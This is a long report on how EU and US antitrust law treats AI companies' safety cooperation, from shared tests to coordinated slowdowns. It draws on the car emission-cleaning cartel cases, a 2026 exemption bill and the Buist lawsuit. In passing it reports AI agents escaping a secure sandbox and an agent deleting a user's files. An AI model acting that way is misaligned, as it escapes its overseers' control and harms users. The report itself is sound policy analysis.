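Customers may benefit from a product directly or value its effect on others, as when someone prefers a detergent that damages rivers less. The Commission can also consider "collective benefits" to a wider group, but only if that group substantially overlaps with the customers, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*. The customers must also be fully compensated for any harm the agreement does to them, according to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*.

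Suppose that a safety agreement costs an AI model's 10 million customers €20 each, or €200 million in total, and prevents €1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the EU's 450 million people. The customers' share of that benefit is only about €22 million, so the agreement fails, even though its total benefit is five times its cost. If the model had 300 million customers and the total cost was the same, their share would be about €667 million and the agreement could pass. An agreement covering a widely used general-purpose model therefore has a better chance than one covering a specialised model, if the companies can prove the size of the benefit at all. That would be very hard for rare catastrophes.

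Some national authorities are more generous. Slaughter and May describe the British and Dutch authorities as more ambitious on this point, and Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) gives Austria as another example. But an agreement among global AI companies would almost certainly affect trade between EU countries, so the companies could not rely on a generous national authority alone.

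It is also unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. This matters because, as Constantin notes, the Commission's only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards covers sustainability. A soft safe harbour is a set of conditions under which the Commission is unlikely to object. According to Luther's *Sustainability European Commission new Horizontal Guidelines*, the guidelines use a broad concept of sustainability based on the United Nations' development goals, which can include worker protection and human rights. A company could argue that the concept also includes preventing an AI disaster.

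Even a favourable answer would help agreements on safety standards more than agreements to slow development. The safe harbour applies only if the agreement does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or if the companies' combined market share is no more than 20%. The leading AI developers together would have a much larger share, and holding back better models would lower the quality of what customers can buy.

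### Two precedents from the car industry

The closest European precedent concerns pollution from diesel cars. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about systems that remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed not to compete by cleaning emissions better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). Daimler revealed the cartel and escaped a fine. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reports that all the companies admitted their part and settled.

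The European Commission's decision on car emission cleaning was the first in which it treated collusion on limiting technical development as a cartel, according to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*. The companies had agreed to hold back technology but had not fixed prices or divided up customers.

The Commission objected to the carmakers' agreement on how well the finished systems should work, but not to their joint work on parts and standards. They had standardised the filler neck for AdBlue, the fluid that these systems use, discussed quality standards for it and developed dosing software. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) lists these projects separately from the violation.

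In the older American case, the federal government encouraged carmakers in the 1960s to work together on devices to reduce smog. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay the devices since as early as 1953, as Time's *Autos* reported. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order both accepted. It prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

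These agreements closely resemble an AI slowdown in form. In both, the leading companies in an industry agree to develop or use technology more slowly than they could, and customers get a worse product than they would under competition. The AI companies' public explanation would not change that. Government encouragement did not protect the American carmakers from a lawsuit.

AI companies, however, would be holding back technology they believed might endanger the public, whereas the carmakers held back technology that would have protected it. Under Article 101(3), AI companies could try to prove a safety benefit, which the carmakers could hardly have done. Neither case shows whether such an argument would succeed, because both ended in settlements. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which revised the American decree, was again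 entered by consent and without findings of fact.

AI developers could do something even closer to what the carmakers did. Suppose five developers agree that each model must pass a common safety test, and also that none of them will spend money on being safer than the test requires. Agreeing on a minimum may well be lawful, but agreeing not to exceed it is almost exactly what the Commission punished in 2021.

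### A pause after a dangerous test result

A narrower proposal than a general slowdown is to pause only when tests find something dangerous. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a later study of American law, includes this among several forms of direct cooperation and credits it to *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They resume once they have met certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk under Hua and Belfield's reasoning depends heavily on which one companies choose:

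- Developers take part voluntarily, under public pressure. This is lawful if each decides alone, but not if they settle the timing together. The notices themselves could also reveal sensitive research.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause. A regulator could treat this as a limit on output, and so as a restriction by object.
- One auditor tests all the models, and developers agree to pause if any of them fails. The auditor can keep each company's secrets, but the companies have still agreed to stop work. The auditor may be liable too. In 2008 an EU court upheld a decision against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped chemical companies run a cartel, although it did not sell the chemicals itself.
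- A law requires developers to test and pause. Companies that only obey it have made no agreement with one another.

The version that best assures each company that its rivals will pause, short of legislation, is thus also among the riskiest.

### From incident reports to limits on training

Taken together, the studies and the car cases support the following order, from lowest to highest risk:

1. Sharing incident reports (very low if public). A published report gives no competitor private insight into another's plans. Private reports are safer if they are old, anonymous and combined with others, but the most useful ones are recent and specific. A company can tell its rivals that an agent deleted a user's files without revealing how it trained the agent or when the next version will appear. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,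 announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025.
2. Common safety tests (low). Standards can help customers compare products. Every affected company should be able to take part in writing the test and to use it on fair terms, and each should remain free to use a different one.
3. Independent audits (low). An auditor can examine secret information and publish only whether a company passed. The risk rises if the auditor passes on secrets or unreasonably turns away a new competitor whose customers expect the audit.
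4. Testing one another's models (moderate). Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in 2025. Testers may learn how a competitor's technology works, and the companies would need to explain why an outsider could not do the testing.
5. Advance notice of a release (fairly high). A company that knows a rival's plans can adjust its own. If the rival may also object to the release, the notice can turn into an agreement to delay it.
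6. A joint pause after a failed test (high). It is limited to a specific danger and ends when the danger is under control, which helps to show that it is indispensable. But companies still agree to stop work, and a regulator may ask why they could not restrict access to the model instead.
7. Joint release dates (very high). Customers wait longer for products that are ready, and no company can gain by launching first. This is close to paying a competitor to delay a launch, a standard example of a restriction by object.
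8. Joint limits on training (highest). These can prevent better products from existing at all. EU judges have held that an agreement among Irish beef processors to reduce capacity restricted competition by object, and the carmakers' case shows that limits on technical progress can be a cartel even without price-fixing.

The studies disagree about some of these steps. Hua and Belfield repeatedly recommend giving the work to a third party. Felstead focuses on direct cooperation between developers because it allows binding commitments and a closer exchange of expertise. For audits and tests, using a third party seems better unless only a competitor has the necessary skill, because it removes much of the legal risk with little loss of safety.

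The studies also differ on refusing outright to release a dangerous product. Hua and Belfield do not draw O'Keefe's distinction between making less of a product and making none, and they warn that a norm against releasing certain products at all may restrict competition by object. Their view is the safer guide for companies in Europe, especially after the carmakers' case.

Regulators have not settled these questions either. According to Law360, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

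## Legal instruments that could permit safety cooperation

American law already gives competitors several ways to get an agreement approved or protected before anyone sues, and researchers have proposed more. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, although the existing routes differ in the protection they offer and the oversight they involve.

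A hypothetical case helps compare the instruments. Three frontier AI companies run the same tests of how much a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and agree to share the results. They also agree that if any company's model crosses a set threshold, all three will hold back models of similar ability for up to 60 days while they work on safeguards. Sharing the results is fairly safe under current law, but a court could treat the delay as an illegal limit on output.

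Suppose a court held the companies liable and found that the delay had cost customers $300 million. Treble damages would be $900 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one of the companies, because antitrust defendants are jointly liable.

| Instrument | Who grants it | What companies disclose | Whom it binds | Time needed | Remaining liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The whole plan, with documents | Nobody; the Department may change its mind | Often months | Suits by anyone, including the Department later |
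| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC or its staff | The whole plan | The FTC, until it withdraws the opinion; a staff opinion binds nobody | Often months | Suits by the Justice Department, states and customers |
| Research venture notice | Nobody; the protection is automatic | Members' names and the venture's nature and aims | Federal and state courts | Up to 90 days after signing to file | Actual damages; full liability for limits on release |
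| Defense Production Act agreement | The President or a delegate, after an Attorney General's finding | The agreement, and discussions that officials attend | Federal and state courts | Probably months; lasts five years | Conduct outside the agreement |
| Statutory exemption (2026 bill) | Congress | Nothing for sharing; written notice for a delay | Federal and state courts | No wait once the bill is law | Full liability if companies can't prove their purpose |
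| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Congress and a federal agency | Whatever the organisation's rules require | Every company above a set size | Probably years to create | Conduct outside the approved rules |

### Advice from the agencies

Companies request a business review letter by describing their plan to the Justice Department. According to Felstead, the Department may state that it does not presently intend to sue, decline to state its intentions, or warn that it will sue if the companies go ahead.

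The FTC gives similar advice through advisory opinions. The full Commission can withdraw an opinion, but it will not act against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped promptly when told to. Neither agency's advice prevents a state attorney general or a customer from suing.

The three companies would probably get a favourable answer about sharing test results, as long as the results revealed no prices or launch dates. If they asked about the delay, the most they could realistically expect is a refusal to answer. Felstead suggests that no AI company had asked for a letter by late 2025 possibly because companies feared such a refusal, which would add to the uncertainty and might lead to an investigation. The three companies could reduce this risk by asking only about sharing test results.

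Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that both procedures are too slow when a danger is urgent. This is a good objection to using them to ask about a particular test result, but it matters less for a standing arrangement, which the companies could submit once, before any model crossed the threshold.

### The withdrawn guidelines

General guidance would help companies that don't want to ask about each project. From 2000 until December 2024, the two agencies' Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors explained how they would analyse joint projects. The guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, but Felstead thinks these would have been little use to the leading AI companies. More usefully, the agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably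 necessary to a genuine joint project, even if they would otherwise be illegal per se.

The Justice Department and the FTC have been working on replacement guidelines. They opened a public inquiry in February 2026 and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, extended the comment deadline to 21 May. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among several groups that asked for guidance on AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). As of August they had issued nothing on AI security, according to Just Security, and in November antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance.

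Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed a shorter joint statement, modelled on the agencies' 2014 statement about cybersecurity. In that statement, the agencies said antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. That reasoning also applies to most test results, but not to a decision to delay a product.

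Even for cybersecurity, a statement left companies uncertain because private plaintiffs and states could still sue, according to Just Security. Congress passed a statute 20 months after the statement.

### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research without requiring anyone's approval. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason in both federal and state cases. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can collect only actual damages. The agencies publish a notice that names the members and describes the venture's aims.

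Joint testing and the exchange of research information fit the Act's definition of a venture. If the three companies' sharing, rather than their delay, had illegally cost customers $300 million, they would owe roughly that amount instead of $900 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so it would not protect their agreement to delay release. The companies could register the testing and each decide alone whether to release its model. A plaintiff might still cite three identical delays as evidence of a secret agreement.

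*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, such as newly discovered vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and reviewable.

This amendment might help less than it seems to, because it would move the delay from the per se rule to the rule of reason, under which courts still look for a benefit to competition and have rejected safety as a defence. The Act directs judges to consider factors "affecting competition", so Congress would also have to tell them to count the prevention of a catastrophe.

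In 2004 Congress extended the Act to standards development organisations, which write voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. Such a body could set the three companies' test and threshold. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so a competitor whose model failed an unfair test could still seek treble damages from those companies.

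### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government invite competitors to cooperate for national defence. The text of the section, on GovInfo and in PocketLaw's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, includes these steps:

1. The official in charge consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies.
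2. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
3. The Attorney General finds in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes the finding.
4. The agreement expires after five years. Under the Energy Department's rules on eCFR, for example, officials can extend it for another five.

Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits, but they must prove that they followed it.

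The government uses this power now. In April 2026 the Justice Department approved an updated agreement among nuclear fuel companies, which it monitors with the FTC and the Energy Department. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that in June a Pentagon official described similar agreements as a way for munitions suppliers to "essentially collude".

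Both agreements aim to increase production, whereas the three AI companies want to hold products back. Section 708 does not clearly rule out an agreement to do so, since the Act's definition of national defence includes the protection of critical infrastructure. The case for using Section 708 would be easier to make if the delay gave government experts time to examine the models. Just Security describes a related problem, in which companies might want to give the government more than the 30 days' early access that a recent executive order requests, but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone.

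Section 708, which Felstead mentions only as a subject for future research, could protect both the sharing and the delay without a new law. But it requires an administration that wants the agreement. The companies could propose one, but they couldn't put it into effect themselves.

### A new exemption from Congress

The usual model for an AI exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the sharing of cyber threat information for security purposes from antitrust law. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. Felstead saw "considerable merit" in the draft.

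Later versions covered more kinds of cooperation. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Bob Latta, also covered exchanges of information to coordinate delays. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers agreements to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI. Sponsors from both parties introduced the bill in both houses on 23 July, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action in the Senate.

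The bill applies to a list of security risks, including help with biological weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control over AI. The three companies could share test results about these risks without notifying anyone, but each would need internal controls on how else it used the results it received. Before a delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the Department's approval or have to observe a waiting period.

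If customers sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they are insubstantial. If the companies succeeded, the customers would recover nothing. But if one company's chief executive had written to colleagues that the delay would give the company's own late product time to catch up, a court might reject the defence, and that company would again face $900 million in damages. The Attorney General could also stop the delay by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk.

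Just Security's argument that the bill is necessary relies on testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. This is direct evidence that the law deters cooperation, but it comes from the industry that would benefit. Just Security's writers, who also developed an earlier version of the proposal, acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may discourage cooperation too. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) said more bluntly that with legal protection, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent".

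In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be useful. One member argued that agencies could correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress could amend a statute. The answers are short and anonymous, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

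The same panel member pointed out that guidance has a limit, because the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. Guidance may therefore be enough for the three companies' sharing, but probably not for their delay.

### Why supervision matters

Two Supreme Court decisions show when government involvement protects industry self-regulation from antitrust law. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) concerned the principle that a state may replace competition with regulation. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. The board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. It argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it was a state agency.

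The Court disagreed by six votes to three. When active members of an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not just have the authority to do so. It must also have the power to veto or change them, and must not take part in the market.

Suppose California put employees of the three AI companies in control of a state safety board, and the board ordered the 60-day delay. The board would be protected from antitrust liability only if the state had a clear policy of limiting competition in this area and an independent official reviewed the delay itself.

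The second case, *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), concerned federal supervision. Investors accused ten investment banks of jointly forcing buyers of popular new shares to pay inflated commissions, buy less attractive shares as well, or buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court held that securities law displaced antitrust law and ended the suit. It relied on four points:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the authority to supervise the conduct.
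- The SEC actually used that authority.
- Applying both bodies of law risked conflicting demands on the banks.
- The conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

The SEC disapproved of the alleged practices, but the Court still ended the suit. Banks must cooperate to sell new shares, and legal cooperation is hard to distinguish from illegal cooperation. The Court feared that juries without the SEC's expertise would confuse the two and deter banks from cooperating lawfully.

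The three AI companies can't make this argument today, because no federal agency has comparable authority over the release of AI models. Congress can change antitrust law, so it could still exempt them without requiring supervision. The 2026 bill mostly takes that approach. The Justice Department would receive a notice of each delay, but nobody would have to review it.

### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

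*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes building government supervision into AI self-regulation from the start by copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must join it to trade securities, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

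In Thomas's version, Congress would create a new agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power and revenue to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum could become that organisation. Each company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors. Major rules would go through public comment and agency review within months. Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, though the agency could later suspend them.

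Under this system the three companies would not need their own agreement. The organisation would set the threshold for biological risk, and a company whose model crossed it would have to run further tests before release. If the model failed those tests, the company would have to fix it or keep it off the market. The organisation could suspend a model released in breach of the rules and fine its developer. If the organisation failed to act, the agency could sue.

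The rule would also bind a fourth company that had refused to join the original agreement. But the rule in Thomas's example stops only the model that crossed the threshold. Stopping the other companies' similar models would require a broader rule, which the agency would have to approve.

Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate rivals without antitrust liability because Congress established the system by statute. *Credit Suisse* supports this, provided that the agency actually supervises. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating the protection expressly.

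*Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, predicts that self-regulatory organisations will develop before Congress acts. The government could encourage them through its purchasing rules, and Congress could write successful ones into law later. The article treats antitrust as the main legal limit on this approach. Until Congress acted, an organisation that shut companies out of the market would risk the same kind of suit that the gas association faced in *Radiant Burners*.

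Supervision does not always prevent collusion. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers belonged to a self-regulatory organisation supervised by the SEC. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public.

An AI organisation would have perhaps a dozen members. Thomas acknowledges that this would concentrate power, but expects the agency to watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands. That is plausible only if the agency has enough experts of its own. If every company has a seat on the board, the board would also need a firm majority of independent directors.

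### The risk of protecting incumbents

Critics fear that an antitrust exemption would help today's leading AI companies stay ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse", and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. ProMarket supports a joint defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but warns that it must not become a front for a cartel.

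A temporary delay does not necessarily favour incumbents, because if three companies hold back their models for 60 days, a fourth can use the time to win their customers. The risk to competition is greater if the three can also restrict the fourth, or if they are so far ahead that no other company can take advantage of the delay. Thomas argues that the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly matter to new competitors, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars, but even an inexpensive rule could exclude them if it required a technique that only the incumbents have mastered.

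Supporters of a limited exemption reply that narrow scope, public records and expiry dates would reduce the danger. A Defense Production Act agreement has all three to some degree. The Attorney General must consider less restrictive alternatives and publish the finding, and the agreement expires after five years. The 2026 bill relies almost entirely on narrow scope.

The bill's scope is also broader than it first appears. Its list of risks includes AI that substantially helps to improve other AI in a way that makes one of the other listed dangers likely, which might eventually describe most frontier models. The bill's ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to the protection for sharing information, so the three companies might agree to deny a new competitor the use of their models and describe this as a limit on dangerous AI. They would still have to prove that safety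 was their only purpose, but only if the competitor could afford to sue.

The bill also requires the government to keep notices of delays secret, so customers and competitors might never learn that an agreement existed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since criminals could use a detailed notice to work out which model was worth stealing. The Justice Department could instead publish the companies' names, the dates and the general type of danger, and withhold the test results.

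Finally, the bill has no expiry date. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the exemption, but it could also end useful protection for unrelated reasons. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that a long-term renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity law had stalled, partly because of political objections to a government cybersecurity agency. Congress could avoid this risk by putting a time limit on each delay rather than on the whole exemption. The three companies' protection for holding back their models would then end after 60 days unless they filed a new public notice, but their protection for sharing test results would continue.

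## The 2026 attempt to coordinate a slowdown and the response to it

In the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies came close to attempting a coordinated slowdown, which legal researchers had until then discussed only as a hypothetical. Felstead had predicted in June that a court might treat a formal pause as illegal per se, that company lawyers would have good reason to advise against one, and that Congress was unlikely to act soon. Events since then partly test those predictions.

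### From the employees' letter to the September essay

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. Five days earlier, members of both houses of Congress had introduced the bill that would protect agreements to delay or limit AI.

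Amodei's essay of 12 September called for the companies themselves to coordinate. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, and wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three rivals publicly agreed with him the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

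Two days later Altman said that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reports.

Amodei and Altman could both have been right about the law, because they may have had different activities in mind. Companies don't need an antitrust exemption to share incident reports or use common tests, but they probably do need one to jointly limit the rate of progress, and a waiver that covers only conversations wouldn't be enough. Amodei's second step includes such limits, so it needed more protection than he requested in the essay.

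The talks also cast some doubt on the claim that antitrust law deters cooperation, because three of the largest developers worked together for weeks without an exemption. If the law deterred them, it deterred them only from the riskier kinds of agreement.

### Officials reject an exemption

The Trump administration first reacted publicly on 15 September, when Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Regulations would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market, and an exemption would then let the protected companies cooperate. This argument is weaker against an exemption alone.

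Ferguson gave a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the President sets AI policy. But the FTC, which he chairs, is one of the two agencies that could issue guidance on safety cooperation, so his suspicion matters even if Congress never votes on an exemption.

Other politicians objected for different reasons. Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the companies wanted rules that could bankrupt them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition (Huamani reports both reactions). A narrower exemption might reassure Hawley, but it would not address Trump's objection.

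The critics may also have been responding to a broader request than the one in Amodei's essay. Law360 reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* also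 lists internal monitoring.

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. A company that stopped its audits might be embarrassed but would not be fined. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start".

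Of Amodei's three steps, the accord supports something like embedded evaluators but leaves out limits on the rate of progress. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The administration thus endorsed the measures that carry the least antitrust risk. That may be a coincidence, since audits also pose the least threat to Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

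The accord is an agreement among competitors. Its promises about audits and oversight are probably lawful, because they don't keep any product off the market. But the President's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust liability if they later coordinated release dates. Government encouragement didn't prevent an antitrust lawsuit against American carmakers in 1969. Press accounts of the accord also mention none of the formal findings required for an agreement under the Defense Production Act.

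### The consumers' lawsuit

When the companies signed the accord, four of them were already defending an antitrust case. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

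The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement to slow improvements to the four companies' competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They ask for treble damages, an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct) and a jury trial.

As Stan points out, the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They don't need to, because under the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers, a sincere fear of competition is not a defence. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object that the companies went ahead without regulation or an exemption, and say they do not object to the companies asking for either.

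The press does not appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December 2026. The companies would normally begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding that request, the judge would assume that the alleged facts are true and consider whether they plausibly describe a violation.

Subscribers can lose at this point. A federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The users alleged that Microsoft forced OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing, so the case is a poor guide to how a judge would treat an alleged slowdown.

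### Whether public statements amount to an agreement

A plaintiff under section 1 can prove an agreement by showing that the companies consciously committed themselves to a common plan. A jury may infer this from their words and conduct, even without a signed contract. However, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a case about regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Competitors often reach the same decision independently because they face the same circumstances.

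The *Buist* plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. In their words, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite only executives' public statements and press reports, and no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

An agreement made openly can still be illegal, but these statements leave its terms unclear. In summarizing the second step, Amodei calls for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" but gives no figure. If OpenAI had released a much stronger model the next day, it would be hard to say which promise it had broken. Altman's remarks about consistent safety requirements and providing confidence are not obviously about speed.

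Suppose Altman had instead replied that OpenAI would hold back its next model until January if Anthropic did the same, and both companies had then waited. The plaintiffs would have had a strong case even without leaked emails, because they could have pointed to a definite promise, a condition and matching conduct.

Lehane's confirmation is better evidence, because it shows that three of the companies were in contact outside these public exchanges. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group had existed since July, according to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026), an analysis credited to ChatGPT-5.6. But contact alone does not show that the companies agreed to slow down. Whether they discussed biological-risk tests or launch dates would make a large difference to the case, and only internal records could show which. Lehane also did not name SpaceXAI, so the claim against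 that company depends more on Musk's public support.

In his essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To someone worried about racing, this is the whole reason to coordinate. An antitrust plaintiff could say that it also describes what a cartel does for its members, by letting each offer customers less without losing them to a rival.

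### Whether subscribers lost anything

To collect damages, the plaintiffs must also show that the agreement cost them money. They argue that a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions. This theory is reasonable because a customer who pays the same price for a worse product has lost something. But proving how much they lost is difficult, especially so early.

As an illustration, suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for a service, and a slowdown makes it worth 5% less than it would have been without one. Each subscriber loses $1 a month. Over the six days between the essay and the lawsuit, each loses about 20 cents, for a total of $4 million, or $12 million after trebling. Over a full year, the total would be $240 million, or $720 million after trebling. Even the six-day figure overstates the loss, since a slowdown would not make a service 5% worse overnight.

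The plaintiffs would also need to show how good the products would have been without the agreement. They could look for models that the companies had planned to release and then delayed. But Basu reports that OpenAI announced a wide range of new products on 29 September, including a personal assistant, which suggests that the company wasn't holding back.

When a company did stop work, it did so for its own reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time. A company with that problem might well pause regardless of what its rivals were doing.

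A plaintiff can get an injunction by showing a threat of future harm, without calculating damages, so the request for an injunction may be the more important part of the case. An order against coordinating the pace of development would end the private form of Amodei's second step. A vague order might also discourage the companies from sharing test results.

### How far the right to petition protects the companies

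Companies are generally not liable under antitrust law for asking the government to restrict competition. This protection is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. It covers lobbying and can also cover lawsuits. JD Supra's *California District Court Grants Motion To Dismiss Antitrust Counterclaims Against Telecommunications Companies* describes an example from a dispute between telecommunications companies.

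The doctrine should protect Amodei's call for a waiver and the companies' approaches to Congress, even if the companies made those approaches jointly. It does not protect the conduct they wanted permission for. For example, two airlines may jointly ask Congress to let them fix fares, but they can't fix fares before Congress agrees.

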